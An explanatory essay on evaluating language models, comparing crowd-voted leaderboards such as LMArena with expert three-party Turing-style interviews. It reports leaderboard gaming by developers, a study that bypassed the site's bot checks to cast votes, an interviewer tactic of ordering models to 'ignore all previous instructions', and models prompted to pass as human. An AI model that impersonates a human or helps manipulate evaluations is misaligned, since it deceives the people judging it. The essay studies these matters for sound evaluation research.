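# Testing language models by expert interview against a human expert, as an alternative to open crowd voting

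## The expert interview test in outline

In an expert interview test, a specialist puts written questions to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to a human expert in the same subject as the specialist. Both follow the same writing rules, and the specialist gives a verdict on them at the end without having been told which is which. The test is an alternative to open crowd voting, in which any visitor to a website can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and pick the better one. The site then uses the votes to rank the models.

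Suppose an organic chemist adds a Grignard reagent (a magnesium compound that attaches a carbon group to other molecules) to a ketone, expecting an alcohol, but gets nearly all of the ketone back. She types this up and asks two parties, X and Y, what went wrong. X suspects damp glassware, since water destroys the reagent. Y suspects that the reagent pulled a proton off the ketone instead of adding to it, and that the ketone re-formed when she stopped the reaction with water. Both explanations are in the textbooks, so she asks what single experiment would tell them apart. X would dry everything and run the reaction again. Y would stop the reaction with heavy water and look for deuterium in the recovered ketone, which should be present if Y is right and absent if X is right. She questions them like this for most of an hour, then writes down which one she thinks is human and how sure she is.

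The chemist is the interviewer, and the human who answers alongside the model is the confederate. The chemist knows the two parties only by their letters, and the organisers release both answers at the same moment so that typing speed doesn't reveal which party is the model. Both parties follow a style guide, which might cap answers at 150 words, forbid bullet points and greetings, and require British spelling. The guide is meant to remove tells, which are features that reveal the source of an answer without bearing on its quality, such as a typing error or frequent dashes. Organisers can also rewrite both sets of answers in a common voice afterwards, which is called style normalisation.

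Her decision about which party is human is an identification verdict. She could instead give a quality verdict by deciding whose answers were better. The two verdicts can differ, because she might feel certain that Y is the model and still take Y's advice back to the lab. For either verdict, the organisers need a pass criterion, a result fixed in advance that will count as the model matching the human expert. The criterion cannot rest on one interview, because an interviewer who guesses will name the human correctly half the time.

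### Turing's three-party game

The format is much older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game in which an interviewer (Turing wrote "interrogator") questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interviewer. They reply in typescript, ideally by teleprinter from another room, so that their voices do not reveal who they are. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interviewer would go wrong as often as before. His criterion therefore compares the interviewer's error rates in the two games, with the game between a man and a woman as the baseline.

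Questions could come from almost any field. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess endgame and an addition problem. The answer to the addition problem comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is off by a hundred. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man naturally would, which evidently included making mistakes.

The test includes a human because an interviewer who only ever met a machine could declare it a machine every time. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) treats the human and the forced choice between two parties as safeguards against this. He points to a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing described another version, with a jury that meets one hidden party at a time. Turing wanted some of those parties to be real men, so that the jury could not say "It must be a machine" without thinking. Shieber calls the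 human the "confederate", and Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, uses "foil". Turing's own term, "witnesses", covers both hidden parties.

Turing did not fix the length of the interview, the skill of the interviewer or the choice of the human. Readers often suppose that he did, because he also forecast in the same paper that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, notes that these figures belong to the forecast and not to the criterion. They have long been used as a pass mark anyway, and *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that later interpretations often put the threshold at around 67 to 70% correct identifications.

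Experimenters have therefore chosen the missing details themselves, and their results are hard to compare. In early 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in which interviewers mistook GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, for the human 73% of the time. In another experiment that year, by Temtsin and colleagues, conversations had no time limit and interviewers identified the older GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer conversations. They may be right, but the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

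A more recent result suggests that time alone is not enough. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and participants, recruited through a university's database, could ask whatever they liked. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A sample of 36 could easily miss a modest ability to tell the model from the human, but even with this much time the interviewers did about as well as chance. A longer interview probably helps only if the interviewer knows how to use the time.

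### The Feigenbaum Test

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum specified both the interviewer and the confederate. He had spent his career on expert systems, programs that hold a large body of knowledge about one narrow field. He objected that Turing's game requires the interviewer to combine every dimension of intelligence into a single judgement of humanness. A machine that could devise physical theories like Einstein but handled ordinary language badly would fail. Some expert systems performed at world-class level on their own tasks, but by his account none of them would have passed.

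So he proposed testing the depth of reasoning rather than its breadth. The organisers choose three fields of natural science, engineering or medicine in advance, though up to ten are allowed. His example was astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the confederate and the interviewer are both specialists who belong to the US National Academies, the country's elite scientific bodies. The interviewer does not know which party is human, and sets problems and asks for explanations and theories "as one might do with a colleague". The test is whether the interviewer can identify the fellow academician at better than chance level. The organisers may repeat the game with new pairs of academicians to improve the statistics.

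The machine meets the challenge if one of the three interviewers cannot reliably identify it. This threshold sounds lenient because Feigenbaum took it from the computer scientist Jim Gray, whose goal for the field was a machine that wins Turing's game 30% of the time, evidently the complement of Turing's 70%. One in three is close to 30%, but Turing forecast the share of wrong identifications, whereas Feigenbaum counted the fields in which an interviewer cannot reliably identify the machine.

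The rule depends heavily on the word "reliably", but Feigenbaum did not say how many rounds are needed to establish reliability. If each field got a single round, three interviewers who each choose correctly 80% of the time would make at least one wrong choice in 49% of contests (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), so a machine that experts can usually spot would pass about half the time. The rule works only because he allowed for repeated rounds.

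The organisers may also decide at the outset to restrict the conversation to the "heavily jargonized and stylized language" that practitioners use among themselves. Feigenbaum wanted to exclude general language ability from the measurement because the programs he knew were poor at it. This is an early form of style matching, since both parties have to write in the same narrow register and awkward everyday English no longer reveals the machine. Feigenbaum thought Turing's version was harder because it demanded breadth, but current models have ample breadth and fluency. They are more likely to be recognised by prose that is too smooth or too neatly laid out. A style guide therefore has to go further than Feigenbaum did and cover layout, length and punctuation, which technical vocabulary does not control.

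### Three changes from open crowd voting

Like open crowd voting, an expert interview test is a blind comparison of two written answers. It differs in who asks the questions, what the model is compared with, and what the organisers hold constant.

The case for having experts ask the questions rests on how little outsiders can tell about expertise. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests without a machine. Harry Collins is a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 and who, by his own account, could not do a calculation in their field. In the first test, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a gravitational-wave physicist, and nine others in the field read the disguised answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

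In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more kinds of people, and had markers score the answers out of 32. Markers who worked on gravitational waves gave their own colleagues an average of 27, Collins 25, astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department 19, and social scientists who knew Collins's work 17. Two social scientists who did not know his work rated everyone about equally, with scores of 19, 20, 17 and 19 in the same order. Each group had only two to four markers, but the results raise the concern that when any site visitor can vote on a technical answer, many voters may be unable to tell experts from non-experts. The first test showed that specialists can also fail to catch someone who has learned to talk as they do, at least when they read a fixed transcript and cannot ask a follow-up question.

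A crowd vote compares models only with each other, so it can show which one people prefer but not whether either is good or how it compares with a human expert. The expert interview test adds a human expert as an outside reference point. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version. A lead expert sets tasks, and each task is randomly assigned to an AI system or a second human expert. The lead expert then accepts or rejects the solution without knowing that an AI is involved. Let p_S be the share of the system's solutions that the lead expert accepts, and p_E the share of the second expert's. The system is worse than the expert if p_S is far below p_E, performs like the expert if the two are about equal, and is superhuman at these tasks if p_S is far above p_E.

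The organisers hold the form of the answers constant, whereas voters on an open site see whatever length and layout each model produced. The Finnish experiment suggests how badly surface features can mislead people. In 23 rounds, Segersven and Henttonen's participants cited colloquial language as their reason for calling a party human. They were right in 2 of those rounds and wrong in 15, where the model had produced the slang, with 6 undecided. The experimenters controlled one feature, length, by instructing the model to match the human's answer. They concede that this may have helped it to pass and that they cannot say by how much.

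Rahimov and colleagues criticise the message limits and enforced gaps between messages in an earlier online game, *Human or Not?*, arguing that such rules equalise the two parties artificially and hide weaknesses that free conversation would expose. This is a reasonable objection to a test of human-likeness, since a person's way of writing is part of what the machine is supposed to imitate. It is much weaker against a test of whether a model knows chemistry, where the organisers want the interviewer to ignore everything that a good copy editor could change.

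### Where the proposal comes from

No published paper or forum post appears to propose the full combination (expert interviewer, expert confederate, shared writing rules) as a replacement for crowd voting. The three-party game comes from Turing, and the use of two experts from one field comes from Feigenbaum. *Using Aesthetic Judgements to Distinguish between Humans and Computers* (2017) records the name "subject matter expert Turing tests" for tests that measure software against human experts in a single subject. Saralajew and colleagues, who build on Feigenbaum, required that the lead expert be unable to recognise the solver from the language of a solution, but their lead expert judges finished solutions and does not conduct an interview.

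Rahimov and colleagues made the closest recent proposal. They recommend domain experts as interviewers, an expert such as a programmer as the confederate, and longer conversations. They include no style guide, do not offer the test as a substitute for crowd voting, and did not try it with experts. Their participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned 50 cents each. An off-the-shelf model passed when participants chatted for two minutes with a single partner. It failed in a stricter version, which gave participants five minutes, a human to compare the model with, and a 50-cent bonus for a correct identification, and used a quiz to screen out the inattentive. Because all four changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them made the model fail.

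Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, has launched a leaderboard called Antidote as a rival to LMArena, the best-known open voting site. Surge AI complains that LMArena's visitors vote within seconds and that nobody checks the facts, so Antidote has experts grade the answers instead. Like LMArena, though, it compares models only with each other, not with a human expert.

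## What open crowd voting measures and where it fails

Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened the voting site that Surge AI set out to rival in April 2023, as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, according to the guide site Local AI Master, has been called Arena since January 2026. The academic project is now a company. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue of its paid evaluation service at $100 million in June.

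### From a vote to a rating

The site chooses two models to answer a visitor's prompt, and the visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. The visitor can pick a winner, call a tie or choose "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison because they could not hold so many strangers to one grading scale. Conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes are based on a single prompt and two answers.

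The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who have not all met each other. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, the power of ten is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that name a winner. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e in place of 10 and without the 400, which changes only the units.) The site's software chooses the ratings that make the votes already cast most probable. These ratings also give predictions for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

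Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 1500 doesn't show whether a model's answers are correct or even acceptable. Voters can reject both answers with the "both are bad" button, but their standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose when the same voters were compared over time. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so voters became harder to please without changing which model they preferred.

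This favours comparisons over absolute grades, including in expert interviews. A specialist who decides whether a model's answers are "good enough" will probably apply a stricter standard next year. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes from the same month on other models that had not changed as a reference, which cut the average trend from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. A confederate whose answers the specialist judges on the same day could serve as a similar reference.

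The top models on the leaderboard now have very similar scores. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first on the text leaderboard for the week to 6 September 2026, with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. All of the top ten scored above 1492. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of decisive votes, and the model in 22nd place, with 1480 points, should win about 46% of its votes against the leader.

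### What the method does well

A benchmark with fixed questions becomes less reliable as the questions leak into training data, whereas Arena's visitors write new ones all day. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which held only 1% of them. No panel of experts could supply questions on this scale. The only expense is computing, because the voters come for free access to the models.

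Chiang and colleagues also checked the crowd's votes against expert judgments. They drew 160 battles (the site's word for a single comparison) between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the unlabelled answers, spending three to five minutes on each battle and looking up facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with these experts in 72 to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

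The crowd's agreement with the experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 Turbo was so far ahead that the experts preferred it in 82.5 to 89.4% of battles. Someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo without reading the answers would have matched the experts about as often as the crowd did or more often (a little less if those percentages count ties as half-wins). The graduate students who served as experts were also not specialists in whatever each visitor asked about.

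Taken together, though, the votes ranked the models correctly, with the crowd preferring GPT-4 Turbo in 76 to 81% of battles. Errors that favour neither side shrink the gap between two models but do not reverse it, and thousands of votes average them out. Errors that consistently favour one side are a bigger problem, because more votes do not remove them.

### Voters who cannot check the answers

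Crowd voters may prefer a wrong answer if it looks right and they cannot spot the error. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated more favourably than those that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Wu and Aji then asked for a separate judgement on each quality, so that accuracy would not be overlooked in an overall rating. This improved the language models' judgements, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd's. The crowd workers may have been unable to judge accuracy even when asked directly, rather than neglecting it in favour of style.

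Arena's voters are not a sample of any profession. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds that voting is voluntary, so the data depend on who visits the site and who chooses to vote. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), such votes reward perceived helpfulness but do little to ensure that responses are factually correct.

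*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical queries. That seems too strong where a visitor can test the answer, for example by running code. It fits the chemist's failed Grignard reaction much better, because a visitor who doesn't know chemistry would have little except the writing to help them decide whether damp glassware or a stray proton was the cause.

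### Length and formatting

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on the site, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that much of the explanation was length and layout. Their remedy, style control, rests on the fact that fitting a Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression. The ordinary version predicts the log-odds of a win for A from the difference between two ratings. Style control adds four more terms:

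log-odds(A wins) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here the βs are the ratings, and the zs measure how far the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the βs and γs from the same votes. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the combined length of the two answers, so an extra 20 tokens (word pieces) counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60) but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1020). If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length coefficient γ₁ is positive, and the regression removes the part of a long-winded model's rating that length explains. The adjusted rating estimates how the model would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and layout.

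Length mattered far more than the other three features. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the leader. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an exception for the search leaderboard in August 2025, which suggests that the adjustment was the default for ordinary chat by then.

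Voters respond to more than these four features. *From Lists to Emojis* documents preferences for links and emoji, which models can exploit to climb the rankings, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's method to emoji and emotional tone. Li and colleagues concede that the data are observational, and adding more features does not solve that problem. Writing out the reasoning, for example, makes an answer both longer and better. The regression cannot cleanly separate the two effects, so it may remove credit that a model earned. Unlike a style guide, which applies before anyone reads the answers, the regression works only on votes already cast, so it cannot make a voter read the short correct answer that they skimmed past.

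### Careless and dishonest votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) examined how many bad votes it takes to change a leaderboard's rankings. They took a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st place. With 1%, the largest move was two places.

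A shift of five places is a smaller effect than it sounds, because the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles and ratings in the middle of a leaderboard are close together. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

Deliberately biased votes distort the rankings more. In the same dataset, giving 10% of the votes to a chosen model regardless of quality raised each of the three models tested by at least four places. Keeping the answers anonymous is a weak defence, because a developer can run an answer through its own model and count how many of the words that model would have been likely to choose. Zhao and colleagues used this method to recognise 91 to 100% of the target model's answers and correctly reject 87 to 90% of the others. In October 2024 they also used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site and got past its bot checks, voting only "tie" to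 avoid contaminating the results.

Arena filters votes. In a small trial by Chiang and colleagues, an early detector that compared each user's votes with the historical pattern caught 13 of 25 abusive users and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 ordinary ones. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

Filtering votes cannot remove honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science undergraduates unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated qualities such as reasoning and organisation separately, but their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can therefore be hard to distinguish careful voters from careless ones using their votes.

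### Private variants and unequal data

The most damaging criticism came from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), which examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let developers test several unnamed variants of a model at once and publish only the result they liked. Meta had 27 variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

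Publishing the best of several scores inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is likely to be lucky. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher.

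The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another that it showed about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

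A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 equally strong entries will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. But the top ten models in September 2026 were within about 15 points of each other, so even an error the size of Arena's figure is enough to move a model several places.

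If the variants really differ, the gain can be larger, and it is not a statistical error. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but the developer finds the variant that voters like best, and that choice reflects all the weaknesses of voters' judgement.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributes battles. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data for their models, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two groups together come to 38.6%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

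More battles give a developer more examples of what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not measure human votes. The result still suggests that a developer can train a model for this audience without making it better in general.

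### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far such tailoring can go. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, took second place on the site at its release. Its score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version" that users could not download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April according to The Decoder (2025), though the site also cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal.

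The operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. A reporter who went through them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers that were often incorrect and far too long, though this is one reader's impression rather than a count. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to an interview reported by The Decoder.

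### Arena in late 2026

Arena has acted on some of the criticism. In reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised to mark retired models and label some scores as provisional. Since September 2025, if a model was on the site anonymously before its release, Arena has tagged its score as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck in the original selection, but not any advantage a developer gained by tuning the model to voters' tastes.

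In November 2025 the site introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard restricted to the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity, and eight occupational leaderboards for fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. According to the changelog, the prompts are selected from those of ordinary users, but Arena's help page says they come from "expert contributors". If the changelog is right, nobody checks whether the voter is an expert. People who ask specialised questions probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but a worried patient can also write a detailed medical question.

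The company has begun to rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. Its Alignment Index, launched that October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions.

Other evaluations keep the voting but use experts as voters. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes a set of 3,355 judgements from 58 expert-level annotators, mostly graduate students, as "substantially more robust" than crowdsourced platforms. The set also differs from Arena's data in ways other than expertise, so this is only weak evidence that experts produce steadier rankings. *LitReview Arena* (2026) cites SciArena, which applies paired voting to questions about scientific literature, and warns that live arenas become expensive when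 experts do the judging.

### What an expert interview would change

Interviews by specialists would help most with unchecked facts. The chemist can keep to questions she can judge, and she has most of an hour to press doubtful answers, which a 1.3-turn conversation rarely allows. Careless clicking and bots would largely disappear because the organisers know who the interviewers are. The organisers also decide how many interviews each model gets, so a popular developer does not automatically collect more data. A style guide would remove most of the effect of length and layout, and the confederate would provide the human reference point that Arena's ratings lack.

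Expert interviews would not change developers' incentives. A company could commission 20 private interview tests and publish the best, or enter a version tuned to sound like a professor while selling a different one. Only rules outside the interview can prevent this, such as registering every test in advance and admitting only models that the public can use. Specialists would also still disagree about open-ended questions, as Zhao and colleagues' students did, so one interviewer's verdict on quality would be weak evidence of what a second would decide.

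Interviews would also have problems that Arena does not. Thirty interviews that split evenly between right and wrong verdicts leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which corresponds to some 130 points on Arena's scale. A test of that size could not separate the first model in the September table from the 22nd. The result also depends on the confederate, since a weak one makes any model look like an expert. Finally, a single recognisably machine-written answer can settle the identification verdict before the chemist has asked anything difficult, whereas in a crowd vote it does no harm because both answers are machine-written.

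## Who should ask the questions

An interviewer can pick out the model by noticing its errors, which takes knowledge of the subject, or by recognizing that it writes like a model, which takes familiarity with AI. Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the other, and the verdict alone does not show which kind it was based on.

### Two routes to one verdict

Suppose the chemist interviews a new pair, X and Y, about a reagent that keeps pulling a proton off her ketone instead of adding to it. She asks how to get the alcohol she wants. X suggests doubling the amount of reagent and warming the flask. Y suggests adding cerium chloride, which makes the reagent far less likely to take a proton. The chemist knows that X's advice will fail, because a ketone that has lost its proton does not react with extra reagent and turns back into the starting ketone when she adds water. She correctly names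 X as the machine.

A software engineer who uses language models every day but has forgotten his chemistry reads the same transcript. He can't tell which advice would work, but he notices that X, while following the style guide, restates each question before answering and gives exactly two reasons for every recommendation. He too identifies X as the model, just as confidently.

Only the chemist's verdict is evidence about capability, because it depends on the model's chemistry, while the other questioner's depends on its prose. If the developer corrected the chemistry but not the prose, she would have to guess and he would still be right. A test that counts correct identifications would score both the same, so the organisers also need the reason for each verdict. Asking for reasons helps, although people often cannot explain their decisions.

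### Lay interviewers

The best-known recent experiment did not recruit interviewers for either kind of expertise. Its first two groups of participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the main results, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication with longer conversations.

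Participants played eight rounds each, four as interviewer and four as confederate. The interviewer held two conversations side by side on a split screen, wrote first in both, and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. After at most five minutes, the interviewer judged which one was human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. The median game was only eight messages long.

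Some of the models received a basic prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interviewer that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who follows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Both versions included recent news and local details that a human participant would know, and the software delayed each reply according to the length of the messages. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interviewers were paying attention.

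The table shows the share of games in which interviewers mistook the machine for the human. Guessing would produce a share of 50%.

| Model and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 games |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, bare prompt | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 |
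| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 |

With both groups combined, interviewers judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. The persona, a paragraph about slang, roughly doubled the rate without changing what the model knew, which suggests that these verdicts don't measure capability.

Interviewers mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Guessing would have made them wrong about half the time, so they evidently noticed a difference between the two parties and misread it. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interviewers comparing each party with their own ideas of a human and an AI. Some chose ELIZA as the human for this reason, with comments such as "I don't think AI would be so rude".

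The questions were mostly social. Interviewers made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked outright whether the other party was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interviewers were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, however, and those who did may have been better interviewers. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suspect that models easily imitate human answers to these questions because their training data are full of them.

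The reasons interviewers gave for their verdicts were also mostly about manner. The most common was linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error. Verdicts were more accurate when interviewers cited how a party handled questions or what it didn't know. One interviewer correctly picked the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". Benjamin Bergen similarly explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making human-like mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge.

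A specialist interviewer may recognise the human expert by an honest gap in memory and the model by its lack of gaps. The identification would be correct and based on subject knowledge, but it would be evidence that the model knows more than the human expert. Organisers would therefore be wrong to count every correct identification as a failure by the model.

Undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they also did better with all but one of the other strategies, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain the difference. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as current slang or where to eat lunch on campus. Two chemists have much more common ground than two psychology students, and much of it concerns their work. This gives some reason to hope that specialists would be better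 interviewers, although GPT-4.5 still fooled the students despite their shared background.

### More time and newer models

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed game length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. Interviewers took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of 150 games, Llama in 56% of 151 and ELIZA in 17% of 95. The median conversation had 22 messages, and interviewers were no more accurate in games with more messages.

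The comparison is cleanest for Llama, because the model and the type of participant stayed the same. Its share fell from 65% to 56% when the time tripled. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the extra time may have helped a little, but these interviewers still could not tell the model from the human.

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran untimed games in which interviewers identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. As a baseline, they also ran Turing's original game, in which interviewers try to tell a man from a woman, and only 16 of 37 succeeded. Games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average and games between a man and a woman lasted 24, which suggests that people found the machine easier to judge. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit stops interviewers before they are satisfied. They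 recommend 14 to 23 minutes if organisers compare the result with chance, and 44 minutes to closely approximate having no limit.

In their own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the interviewer was right. This is weak evidence that length has no effect, because with one error in 37 games, accuracy barely varied. Interviewers also chose when to stop, and someone who spots the machine at once ends the game early, so short games will tend to be the easy ones.

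The model and the prompt probably account for much of the 97%. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to write formally, in at most two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's interviewers had only five minutes, but they identified GPT-4o, a later model with a bare prompt, in almost four out of five games. Interview length can therefore explain at most the gap between that rate and 97%.

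Newer tests support the same conclusion. In Segersven and Henttonen's test, Finnish participants did no better than chance in games of 30 to 100 minutes. They had to complete at least three exchanges before giving a verdict, and each participant asked and answered questions on the same screen, which may have divided their attention. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) placed 17 people and 19 language models in mixed discussion groups where everyone both judged and answered, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants who read group discussions picked out the human one 61% of the time, and discussion length had no significant effect on their accuracy.

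None of these experiments recruited subject specialists as interviewers. For future work, Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more and interviewers who are experts in AI or psychology. No one appears to have published a three-party test in which a specialist interviews both a current model and a colleague from the same field. The evidence on expertise therefore comes from other kinds of experiment.

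### Interviewers who know AI

Ordinary familiarity with chatbots does not seem to help. In all three of Jones and Bergen's groups, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish experiment, 83% used language models at least monthly. Using a chatbot to write emails probably teaches people its default style, which a persona or style guide removes.

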